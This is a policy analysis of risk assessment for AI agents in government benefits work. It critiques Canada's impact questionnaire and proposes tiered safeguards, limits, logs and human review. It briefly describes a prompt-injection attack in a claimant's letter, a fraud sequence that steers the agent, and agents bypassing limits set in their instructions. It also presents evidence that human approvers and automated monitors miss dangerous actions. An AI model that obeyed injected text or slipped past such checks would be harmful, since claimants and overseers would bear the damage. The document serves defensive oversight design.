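The other question is whether the algorithm will continue to learn as the department uses it. A team could truthfully answer no because the supplier's model stays fixed, even if the agent keeps notes on past cases and consults them in later ones. Those notes can change the agent's behaviour as much as new training could, so the question should cover anything the agent stores and reuses.

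The 2025 wording also includes a question about whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system is unavailable for a long time. This question suits agents well because staff may no longer know how to do a job that an agent has done for a year.

### Questions that are missing

Six questions that matter for agents have no real equivalent on the form. For each, the table gives the closest existing question, in its 2025 wording, and possible answers for the two agents. These answers are also invented.

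| Missing question | Closest existing question | Payment agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions can it take? | Does it connect to other IT systems? | Change payments, send letters | Install software, restart servers, delete records |
| How many actions can it take before a person looks? | Is the automation partial or full? | A month of cases | A night of maintenance |
| Can it obtain further access? | Is there a process to control access to the system? | No | Yes, because it manages accounts |
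| Does it call other agents? | Does it connect to other IT systems? | No | Yes, a supplier's backup agent |
| What untrusted content does it read? | Who collected the input data? | Letters from claimants and employers | Error messages and support requests |
| How quickly do errors multiply? | What proportion of clients will it apply to? | About 1,000 cases a day | Thousands of records in minutes |

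The question about connecting to other IT systems takes a yes-or-no answer, which leaves out what a system can do through the connection. The triage tool reads one database and the payment agent can change payments in another, but both get 4 points.

The list of capabilities comes closer, because one box covers systems that recommend courses of action "and in some cases trigger specific actions". But ticking the box does not affect the score, because the system area of version 0.10.0 has a maximum of 0 points. The box also doesn't reliably identify systems that act. According to the Government of Canada, the department responsible for the pay assistant ticked it, then wrote that the assistant works "without ever taking action itself".

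In the Government of Canada's 2025 wording, the access question is whether the department can grant, monitor and revoke permission to use the system. The answer helps assessors understand who can operate the agent, but not which accounts the agent can operate or whether it can give itself more. If the maintenance agent can create an administrator account, assessors can learn little from its current permissions about what it could do tomorrow.

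Calls to other agents create a similar problem. The supplier's backup agent might be able to erase the copies that made the maintenance agent's deletions reversible. An assessor who looked only at the maintenance agent's own permissions would miss this and rate the effects too low.

For untrusted content, the form has a question about who collected the data, not who wrote it. The Government of Canada published the work permit assessment with the answer "Your institution", worth 1 point, although the department explained that most of the data came directly from applicants. That answer is accurate and does little harm for tools that apply fixed rules. But a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. A claimant's letter could contain a sentence telling the payment agent to approve the highest rate, and the answer would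 still be "Your institution" because the department collected the letter.

The form doesn't account for the speed of errors because it covers how bad a decision's effects are and, since 2025, what share of clients the system will apply to. Neither depends on how many mistakes happen before someone can stop them. An officer who handles 20 files a day and misunderstands a rule that matters in one file out of 50 makes about two mistakes in a five-day week. An agent with the same misunderstanding that handles 1,000 files a day makes about 100. If the department checks only once a month, the agent could make more than 400 wrong payments before a check.

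In this example, the missing questions also change which agent looks more dangerous. The payment agent scores 7 points more than the maintenance agent on the existing form, entirely because it uses personal information and makes decisions in a listed field. But the maintenance agent can obtain more access, call another agent and cause damage faster. Different invented answers could reverse this comparison, so the example shows only that an assessor can't tell from the present score which agent needs closer supervision.

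### Whether the existing fields are enough

A defender of the questionnaire could reply that it already covers most of this. It includes a question about whether automation is partial or full, and fields for describing the system's role, output and data processing. A department can use these fields to list every tool an agent has. Descriptions can also be more precise than tick-boxes, as they are in the pay assistant's form.

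That is a good reason to keep the fields. A peer reviewer who knows that the pay assistant never acts can concentrate on its advice and check whether the finished system still works that way. Departments assessing an agent could list its permissions in these fields without waiting for a new version of the form.

The label "partial automation" is much less informative. The pay assistant and the work permit tools both have it, and both got 2 points, although the pay assistant only gives advice and the work permit tools change an official record. According to the Government of Canada, these tools send their approvals of eligibility directly to the immigration department's case management system.

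The label is accurate in both cases, because an officer makes the final decision. But it describes only how much of a decision the system makes. An agent could leave every final decision to an officer and still send letters, close files and change addresses, and the label wouldn't cover those actions.

The descriptions explain such differences but add no points to the score. Two departments could give identical answers to the scored questions for two payment agents, one with a limit of $50 per change and the other with no limit. Both agents would get the same score and level, even if the departments described the limits honestly.

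At Level II, a peer reviewer could notice the missing limit and recommend adding one. But the department could decline, and the level would stand because every answer would be correct. Lenient answers and a deduction could put the payment agent at Level I, where nobody outside the project would have to read the description before the agent started changing payments.

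## Choosing criteria for systems that act

The Canadian questionnaire adds few points for what an agent can do or for how little supervision it has. Since 2025, researchers and public bodies have proposed classification schemes that focus on those features. Most describe an agent without rating its risk, so an organization that adopts one still has to decide how to translate that description into a risk tier.

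### Scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers intend an agent to work without involving its user. It sets out five levels, each named after the user's role while the agent works. The table applies these levels to the benefits office.

| Level | User's role | What the benefits officer does |
|---|---|---|
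| 1 | Operator | Works through the claim and calls on the agent for a search or a calculation |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but leaves the work to it |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

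Both invented agents from the questionnaire test, the payment agent and the maintenance agent, would be at Level 5, because nobody approves their actions.

A level number means little without the name of the scale. Even the same label can refer to different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, covers a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2 and helps only when a person calls on it. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at Level 3, and the agent does most of the work. An agent that drafts a message for a person to approve is at Level 2 on the Canadian government's scale, but Feng and colleagues would probably put it at Level 1. An assessment should therefore state in words who approves which actions, even if it also gives a number.

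Feng and colleagues also count an AI system as a user if it makes the original request. An agent that checks every step with another agent could therefore be at Level 1 even though no person is involved. This definition is reasonable for engineers who want agents to work well together, but a government assessor should count only people as users.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body verify a developer's claim about autonomy by testing the agent and certifying the highest level at which it may operate. The tester lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If the agent's success rate is below a chosen threshold, the tester repeats the tasks, giving more help each time, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needs determines the level.

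This test could mislead a risk assessor. An agent that often makes mistakes would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy level even if the department planned to run it unsupervised. The assessor should rate the supervision the agent will have in practice and treat the help it needs to pass as evidence of how reliable it is.

### Why autonomy and harm are separate

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous, yet it can do little damage by itself.

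The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) therefore describes an agent's authority separately from its autonomy. Authority means the actions the agent may take, from reading data to full administrative control. In a summary of its approach, the World Economic Forum (2025) gives a robot vacuum cleaner as an example of medium autonomy with low authority. A personal assistant that can act for its user across several systems needs much more scrutiny. The Forum considers both features design choices. A department can therefore make an agent safer by removing a permission, without reducing its autonomy.

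Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes how likely a failure is from how bad it would be, and treats risk as a combination of the two. Greater autonomy and more complex tasks make errors more likely. Sensitive data, permission to change records and actions that are hard to undo make errors worse. It lists access to outside systems under both, because outside content can mislead an agent and the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them.

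Suppose one agent searches past rulings without supervision and makes 200 mistakes a month. Each mistake wastes five minutes of an officer's time, for a total of about 17 hours. Another agent issues payments under an officer's close direction and makes one mistake a month, but that mistake sends $50,000 to the wrong account. The second agent is less autonomous and makes far fewer mistakes, but it is clearly more dangerous.

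Read-only access is not always safe, though. An agent that reads confidential files and can also search the web might include a claimant's details in its search terms. It could also give an officer bad advice that the officer accepts.

Close supervision does not guarantee safety. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval to do so. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the user can enable the second agent with a simple approval.

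Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), the complexity of their goals, and the range of tasks they can do. They give a 3 for autonomy to both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, when it has access to tools. Claude also gets a 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo gets a 1 because it can affect only the game.

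An assessor rates efficacy by combining the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with limited effects gets a 1 in a simulation, a 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and a 3 if it handles physical objects directly. These categories are hard to apply to office software. The payment agent changes real payments with no person in between, but it doesn't handle physical objects, so it fits none of the three environments. Its rating could be anywhere from 2 to 4, depending on which environment the assessor picks and how large the effects seem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve them. For a benefits agent, these factors would be more useful than the choice of environment.

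Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the four ratings as a profile instead of combining them into a tier. The profile can change when someone gives the same model new tools. It gives a reviewer more information than a single number would, but it does not determine which safeguards a department must apply.

### One tier for the whole agent

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) do calculate a tier. Staff rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the actions it can take, how many people it could harm, whether its actions are reversible, what it remembers and how sensitive its data is. They also choose one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. A single rating of 3, or autonomy at Level 5, puts the agent in the high tier. Both invented agents would be in that tier, although the Canadian questionnaire put them at Level II.

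This is a worst-case rule, like the one in Australia's pilot. The average rating that Liu and colleagues also calculate can never change the result, although they say it helps to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones. An agent is low-risk only if all its ratings are 1, and a single 2 makes it medium-risk. An agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one rating above 1, so the worst-case rule already excludes it from the low tier.

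The rule also puts very few agents in the low tier. Liu and colleagues rate seven typical agents as examples, four as high-risk, three as medium-risk and none as low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept is medium-risk, although their table of coding assistants lists it as low-risk.

Their transaction agent example has a more serious problem. They describe these agents as able to make purchases and payments, but give them a 1 for the actions the agents can take. They define a 1 as "read-only or advisory" and say that full authority to execute transactions should get a 3. Correcting this rating alone would move the transaction agent from the medium tier to the high one. As published, it ranks below a system that only gives advice, because the advisory system gets a 3 for sensitive data. An assessor could prevent this mistake with a real agent by checking its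 permissions before choosing a rating.

A single tier still has advantages. A claimant can look it up, and one senior official can take responsibility for it. It also applies to actions that nobody thought to list, which matters when an agent chooses its own steps.

The drawback is that a "high-risk" rating does not identify what to watch. The payment agent may mostly read files, and a reviewer who treats every step as equally dangerous will have less time to check the payments.

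### A tier for each kind of action

IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells office automation, gave each kind of action a separate tier when it built an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

About 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, are in the lowest tier, and the agent resolves these without an engineer. Another 30%, such as corrections to how two systems exchange data, are harder to reverse. The agent can diagnose these problems but needs an engineer's approval to fix them. The remaining 10% include security changes, which the agent does not handle at all.

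In the Dayos tiers, an action's tier can depend on how the action is described. Access requests are in the lowest tier and permission changes are in the highest, but granting someone access usually means changing a permission. The company also considers every action in the lowest tier reversible, including password resets. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may read confidential files before anyone notices, and resetting the password again won't undo that. The assessor needs to ask whether the department can reverse an action's effects, which is harder than reversing the action itself.

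For the two invented agents, an assessor could base the tiers on reversibility, scale and who is affected. An action would be high-risk if its effect could be permanent and serious, or if it could seriously harm many people before anyone checks. It would be medium-risk if it affects people outside the team but the department can remedy the effects. All other actions would be low-risk. The table compares the results with a single tier under the rule from Liu and colleagues.

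| Agent and its single tier | Action | Can the department undo the effect? | Who could be affected before a check? | Action-level tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent: high | Read a claim | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | Low |
| | Confirm that a form has arrived | Yes, with a second letter | Many claimants, slightly | Medium |
| | Change a payment | Usually, but late | A month of claimants | High |
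| | Send a letter with medical details | No | One claimant per letter | High |
| Maintenance agent: high | Clear temporary files | Nothing of value to restore | Nobody | Low |
| | Restart a server | Yes, within minutes | Everyone using the service | Medium |
| | Delete records | Only if backups survive | Anyone the records concern | High |
| | Create an administrator account | Not what the account has been used for | Anyone with data on the system | High |

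The action-level tiers show which permissions make each agent dangerous, and the department can lower an action's tier by limiting those permissions. Suppose the department limits the payment agent to changes of $50 and checks its work every day. At 1,000 cases a day, with one change per case, the agent could misdirect at most $50,000 before a check. A $50 error is also much less likely to leave someone unable to pay rent, so changing a payment might drop to the medium tier. Under the rule from Liu and colleagues, the agent would stay in the high tier whatever the limit, because it still works without approval.

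Rating each kind of action separately is more precise but takes more work. If each of the 409 systems in Canada's AI Register had ten kinds of action, officials would need more than 4,000 ratings, and few members of the public would read them. A team could also hide a dangerous action under a vague label such as "update the claim record", which might cover both correcting a spelling mistake and changing the bank account that receives the money.

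The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that follows the 2025 report, combines the two approaches. An organization gives each deployment one risk tier, then classifies the agent's actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also keeps a register of actions with serious consequences, recording why each one matters and whether it is reversible.

A government could similarly publish one tier for the agent, along with the list of actions it is based on. That tier should be at least as high as the highest tier assigned to any of those actions. Claimants would then have a simple answer, and a reviewer who disagreed with it could point to a particular action.

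### When harmless actions combine

The hardest problem for action-level tiers is that a sequence can be dangerous even if each action in it looks safe. Suppose the payment agent can also correct addresses and replace lost cheques. A wrong address is easy to fix, and a replacement cheque does little harm if it goes to the right person. But a fraudster could write to the department, persuade the agent to change a claimant's address, and then report her cheque lost. The agent would send the replacement to the fraudster.

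Repetition can have the same effect. An agent with a limit of $50 per change could move $2,000 by making 40 changes to one claim, so the limit also has to apply to the total. Mistakes can also build up from one step to the next. In IMDA's example, an agent makes up an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock in later steps.

When a system has several agents, the risk is harder to see because each agent may have passed its own assessment. The World Economic Forum warns that a system can breach an organization's policies even if every part of it is certified. It recommends that an agent working for another agent use only the permissions that both of them have. Under that rule, the maintenance agent couldn't get the supplier's backup agent to erase copies that the maintenance agent had no permission to erase. But the rule would not stop the cheque fraud, because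 the payment agent has permission for both steps.

An assessor can't realistically rate every combination of actions, because ten kinds of action produce 90 ordered pairs and 720 sequences of three, even without repeats. It is more practical to write down what each rating depends on. Replacing a cheque is low-risk only if the address is right, so changing an address should have the same tier as sending a cheque to a stranger. Deleting a record is reversible only if a backup exists, so changing the backup settings should have the same tier as permanent deletion.

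IMDA also recommends taint tracing, in which staff map how untrusted data could move through a system. In the cheque example, the map would show that text from a stranger's letter can reach the address field and determine where money goes. Neither method will catch everything, so for an agent with many permissions, the assessor might reasonably set the published tier above the tier of any single action.

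### What the settings can show

An assessor can check some criteria by reading an agent's code instead of relying on the team's description. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated agents this way, without running them. The agents were in applications that use AutoGen, open-source software for building agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Other settings determine whether it can run the code it writes and whether it works in an isolated part of the computer.

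This method takes little effort and avoids the danger of testing an agent that might do damage, but it can't show how the agent behaves with real users or in an unfamiliar situation. The table shows what an assessor could read from the settings and what would still need judgement.

| Criterion | What the settings show | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Tools and account permissions | What a broad tool could do |
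| Supervision | Required approvals, spending limits and rate limits | Whether people look properly before approving |
| Further access | Rights to create accounts or start other agents | What another organization's agent might do on request |
| Reversibility | Backups and how long they last | Whether anyone notices in time, and what a person has lost by then |
| Scale | Number of records within reach and the maximum speed | How many people an error would really affect |
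| Severity | Type of data and size of payments | What the loss means to the person |

The list of tools alone can understate what an agent can do. IMDA points out that some agents operate a computer and browser by clicking and typing. Such an agent might have only one tool on its list but be able to do almost anything its user account allows, so the assessor would also need to examine the account's permissions.

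It also matters where a limit is set. A developer can write "never change a payment by more than $50" in the agent's instructions, or program the payment system to reject larger changes. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in its instructions. The World Economic Forum wants every limit on an agent's authority to be backed by a technical control. An assessor should lower a rating because of a limit only if a part of the system outside the agent's model enforces it.

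Permissions also don't establish whether an agent has the legal right to act. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical controls may determine which resources an agent can reach, but not the authority under which it acts. The payment system might accept the agent's changes even if the law requires an officer to make them. The department's lawyers have to determine whether the agent can legally make those changes before anyone chooses a tier.

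### Whether raters agree

Cihon and colleagues tested whether people who read the same code reach the same ratings. Three researchers rated ten applications as lower, middle or higher on five features. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Feature | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| How the agents' interactions are organized | 0.67 |
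| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| How easily people can see what the agent does | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |
| **All features** | **0.64** |

The overall result was fairly good, but agreement was lowest on actions, which matter most for action-level tiers. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use other software alongside AutoGen, so no single setting shows everything an agent can do.

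The low figure partly reflects the choice of applications. In the final ratings, eight of the ten were in the highest category for actions, so raters would often have agreed by chance, and kappa makes a large correction for chance agreement. If the individual ratings were split the same way, a kappa of 0.30 would mean two raters agreed about 78% of the time. Ten applications are also too few for a precise estimate.

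Even a clear setting can lead to inconsistent ratings. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one agent that consults a person and others that work without one. Yet the final ratings for human involvement put Dream Team in the most autonomous category and GraphRAG in the least autonomous one, although the scoring key puts mixed cases in the middle. The raters may have had good reasons, but a scheme needs a rule for systems whose parts have different settings. For a risk tier, the safest rule would be to base the rating on the least supervised part that can do serious harm.

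The high agreement in *Beyond the Mandate*, the study of threats to an agent payment system, is encouraging for severity ratings, but its participants rated threats that someone had already identified. An assessor who assigns action-level tiers also has to list the actions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may reach different results with their scheme, but do not report testing how often this happens.

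Before adopting action-level tiers, an organization could test both steps by having several assessors independently list and rate the actions that the same agent's permissions allow. If they rate the same action differently, clearer definitions may solve the problem. If one assessor lists "change a bank account" and another doesn't, the organization needs a better way to find actions before it works on how to rate them.

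## Requiring measures for agents at each tier

Action-level tiers need accompanying measures, and most of those in the Directive have an equivalent for agents. For example, the duty to protect data becomes a limit on permissions, and the duty to document decisions becomes a log of actions. Human review is harder to adapt because an agent can act much faster than an officer can read.

The strictest measure is not to use an agent for a task at all. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI*, the five-country joint guidance recommends that organizations use agents only for defined, low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Government of Canada considers agents best suited to internal work in which public servants authorize the consequential actions. The hypothetical payment agent changes benefits without anyone's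 approval, so it fits neither description, and a department would have to add many measures before using it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The Government of Canada recommends giving an agent read-only access by default and adding the power to edit or send only for the step that needs it. The payment agent could then open only the claim it is working on, and would lose access when the case closes. IMDA adds that an agent should not be able to pass on its permissions or have more permissions than the person who granted them. These restrictions also limit the damage from an attack, since the agent can't leak claims it can't open. The main drawback is the extra work for staff. Someone has to work out what each step needs, and if the permissions are too narrow, officers have to finish the cases that the agent can't.

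Spending and volume limits cap the damage from errors that an agent's permissions allow. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer (base salary plus a margin). The agent never receives the salaries or bank details, which stay in a protected part of the system.

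A benefits office could set a daily ceiling in the same way. If the agent's payment changes normally come to $30,000 a day, the payment system could refuse anything beyond $36,000. The ceiling should apply separately to increases and reductions, because otherwise the agent could underpay 100 claimants and overpay another 100 without affecting the total. An official also needs the power to raise the ceiling quickly, since a wave of layoffs could push the agent over it when the most people need their payments.

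### Delaying and stopping an action

A delay holds an action for a set time so that an officer or the claimant can cancel it. It would work best for benefit reductions. The agent's letter could give the date the payment will drop, and a claimant with a missing document could send it before she loses any income. However, the program would overpay some people for a few more days. Delaying an increase would make a claimant wait for money she is owed, so the office should pay increases at once unless her bank account has just changed.

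The Government of Canada also recommends a "kill switch" outside the agent, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the agent itself. In one example, an agent allowed only to draft replies pauses automatically and alerts staff if it tries to close a case.

How much a stop helps depends on the agent's speed. If the payment agent handles 1,000 cases evenly over eight hours, it completes about two a minute, so a stop that comes ten minutes late lets through about 20 more cases. The maintenance agent can delete thousands of records in that time. A person with a stop button is too slow for that agent, so the department has to rely on volume limits and backups.

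Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause problems. The payment agent, for example, might have changed a payment but not yet sent the letter explaining it. The department therefore needs a list of unfinished cases and enough trained staff to complete or reverse them. The Directive requires continuity plans only at Level III and above, but any department that uses an agent for daily work needs a plan.

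### Logs, identification and recourse

Under the Canadian guidance, the log has to be in a system the agent can't change. The Government of Canada wants it to cover the tools the agent used, the actions it took and the approvals people gave, but to include raw data only when oversight, security or the program requires it. The payment agent's log would need some raw data, because an officer can't restore a payment without knowing the old amount. The log would then contain sensitive records that also need protection.

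Governments differ on whether a log should include the model's written reasoning. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), suggests recording it to help explain decisions. IMDA warns that the reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An auditor can use it to find cases worth checking, but should judge each case by comparing the agent's action with the claimant's documents.

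Both staff and people outside the department need to be able to identify the agent. If it has its own account, staff can tell its changes from an officer's. People outside need to know that they are dealing with software and how to reach a person. Singapore's framework recommends giving people who interact with agents both pieces of information, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. For the payment agent, this would take only two sentences in each letter.

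Recourse costs more because people have to provide it. If 1% of the agent's 1,000 daily letters lead to a complaint, and each complaint takes an officer half an hour, complaints will take up five hours a day, most of one officer's time. The Directive provides recourse for decisions, but an agent can also harm people through other actions, such as sending someone's medical details to the wrong address. The officer who answers complaints should therefore be able to correct any of the agent's actions, and should search the log for other people affected by the same mistake.

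### How often people approve, interrupt or look away

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its programming agent, Claude Code, and almost a million actions by agents that customers built on its models. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work.

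About 73% of actions by the customers' agents seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A model made these classifications from limited context and sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds. The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for a benefits office because Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, and the payment agent writes to a claimant in every case.

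Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests turned off.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice when the agent is wrong, which an approval rate alone can't show. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each session included one approval request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. Even so, a department would need strong evidence of its own to assume that its officers do much better after hundreds of requests.

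People did better in a shorter test with plainer descriptions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions blocked about 60% of the ones that went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested. They spent 142 seconds on average, about eight seconds per action. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, far more than an officer would see in normal work.

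Fatigue also leads people to stop reviewing requests or to let agents act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described no longer reviewing the information in requests because of time pressure or fatigue. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an agent should be given more freedom.

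### What approval would cost the benefits office

Suppose the payment agent handles 1,000 cases a day, and an officer has to approve both the payment change and the letter in each one, which makes 2,000 approvals a day. The table assumes that each officer can spend six hours a day on approvals.

| What the officer does | Seconds per approval | Hours per day | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a short description of the action | 16.3 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
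| Reads the likely effect, with links to the evidence | 33.2 | 18.4 | 3.1 |
| Opens the claimant's file | 300 | 166.7 | 27.8 |

The first two times are medians from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), and the third is an assumption. In that study, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With short descriptions, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the evidence assembled for them, they approved 24%, but they also refused more legitimate requests (14% instead of 8%).

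Approving from the short description would take far less staff time than opening every file, but each officer would have to make more than 1,300 approvals a day. Suppose the agent makes 20 wrong payments a day and the officers catch 5% of them, the same share Anthropic's testers caught late in their sessions. Nine hours of work would then prevent one wrong payment. Opening every file would probably catch many more, but it would take 28 officers. If an officer can handle 20 cases a day without the agent, the whole job would take 50 officers, so checking the agent would take more than half that staff.

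The office could save most of this time by reviewing fewer cases and reviewing each one properly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases involve a payment change above $50 or a letter with medical details. An officer opens the file for each of these and approves both actions together. Officers also check a random 40 of the other 900 cases. At five minutes each, the 140 reviews take 11.7 hours, which is about two officers' work.

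If 2% of the unreviewed cases are wrong, the random checks have a 56% chance of including at least one on any given day and a 98% chance over five days. The checks would therefore reveal a recurring mistake within about a week, if the officers recognize it.

This result depends heavily on the $50 limit. Many corrections would probably exceed that limit, since the Canadian employment department's median estimate is $300. If half of all cases exceeded it, the office would need seven or eight officers.

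Staffing also depends on how well the agent chooses which cases to refer to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach a reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews, or eight hours of work at five minutes per review.

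### Alternatives to approving every action

Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a requirement adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the workload figures support it for routine actions.

Anthropic's preferred alternative, in which people monitor the agent and step in when needed, is less convincing for benefits decisions than for programming. A programmer can interrupt an agent and test the code before releasing it, but a benefits officer can't recall a letter, and a wrong amount looks much like a correct one. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

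Another option is to set rules in advance. Some participants in Yan's study did this for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for participants who reviewed every action. A department should therefore write rules that allow or forbid an action outright, such as "never change a bank account", and use "ask" only where an officer has time to open the file.

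An officer could also approve a plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as one way to reduce fatigue. For example, one approval could cover correcting 40 claims that used the same employer's wrong wage records. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

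Automated checks that examine each action before it happens have shown the most promising results. In the test with 1,053 people, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues tested a different check, which tracks where an agent's data came from. For one agent, it reduced the runs with an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

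Neither result shows that such a check would detect a wrong benefit amount, which is less obvious than a dangerous command. Where the rules are fixed enough, the benefits office could build a more suitable check that recalculates each payment with an ordinary program. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that automated checks are better than constant approvals but points to the 11% that got through. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm. A department can do both, using permissions to limit the damage from whatever the check misses.

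### What developers disclose about safeguards

Departments that buy an agent may find it hard to learn which of these measures it supports. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), still the current edition on the index's website, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
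| Detailed records of its actions | 10 |
| An isolated environment for it to work in | 9 |
| Stable details that let websites recognize it | 7 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

For 21 of the agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Six agents made their web traffic look like an ordinary browser's. Developers of business platforms generally leave this disclosure to their customers, so a benefits office using one would have to write the notice itself.

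Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents and found none in 135 of the 240 cases. Business agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of the information missing. A department is most likely to buy this kind of agent, and some of these products offer no way to stop one agent without stopping all of them.

The index relies on public documents and correspondence, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. It may therefore miss some safeguards and include others that don't work well. A department can test some safeguards itself in an afternoon by giving the agent a test case, stopping it halfway and checking the log.

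### Measures for the payment agent

The payment agent scored Level II on the Canadian questionnaire, so the Directive would not require anyone to approve its actions. The Government of Canada's guidance on agents is stricter. It recommends a confirmation step before an agent sends, spends or changes anything, unless the effect is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. DTA also wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

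The table applies these ideas to the tiers assigned to the agent's individual actions. "Existing rules" includes official guidance, which may not be binding. The amounts and periods are invented. Based on the earlier figures, handling approvals, random checks and complaints would require about three officers in total.

| Measure | Low tier: read a claim | Medium tier: confirm that a form has arrived, change a payment by up to $50 | High tier: change a payment by more, send medical details | Basis |
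|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Current claim only | Power to edit or send only during that step | Power to act only after approval | Existing rules (Government of Canada, IMDA) |
| Volume and spending limits | 1,200 claims a day | $50 in total per claim, plus daily ceilings on increases and reductions | The approved amount | Existing rules (Government of Canada) for volume; proposal for amounts |
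| Automated check | None | Recalculates each payment | Same, before the officer sees the case | Supported by evidence from other kinds of work |
| Approval | None | None, once tests show that errors are minor; 40 random checks a day | Officer opens the file and approves each case | Existing rules (Government of Canada) |
| Planted errors to test officers | None | Monthly, among the random checks | Monthly; the agent loses the permission if officers miss more than one in five | Supported by evidence that people approve dangerous requests |
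| Delay | None | Reductions wait overnight | Reductions wait ten days after the letter, or until an officer answers an objection | Proposal |
| Action log | Each claim opened | Old and new values of each change | Same, plus who approved it | Existing rules (the Directive, Government of Canada) |
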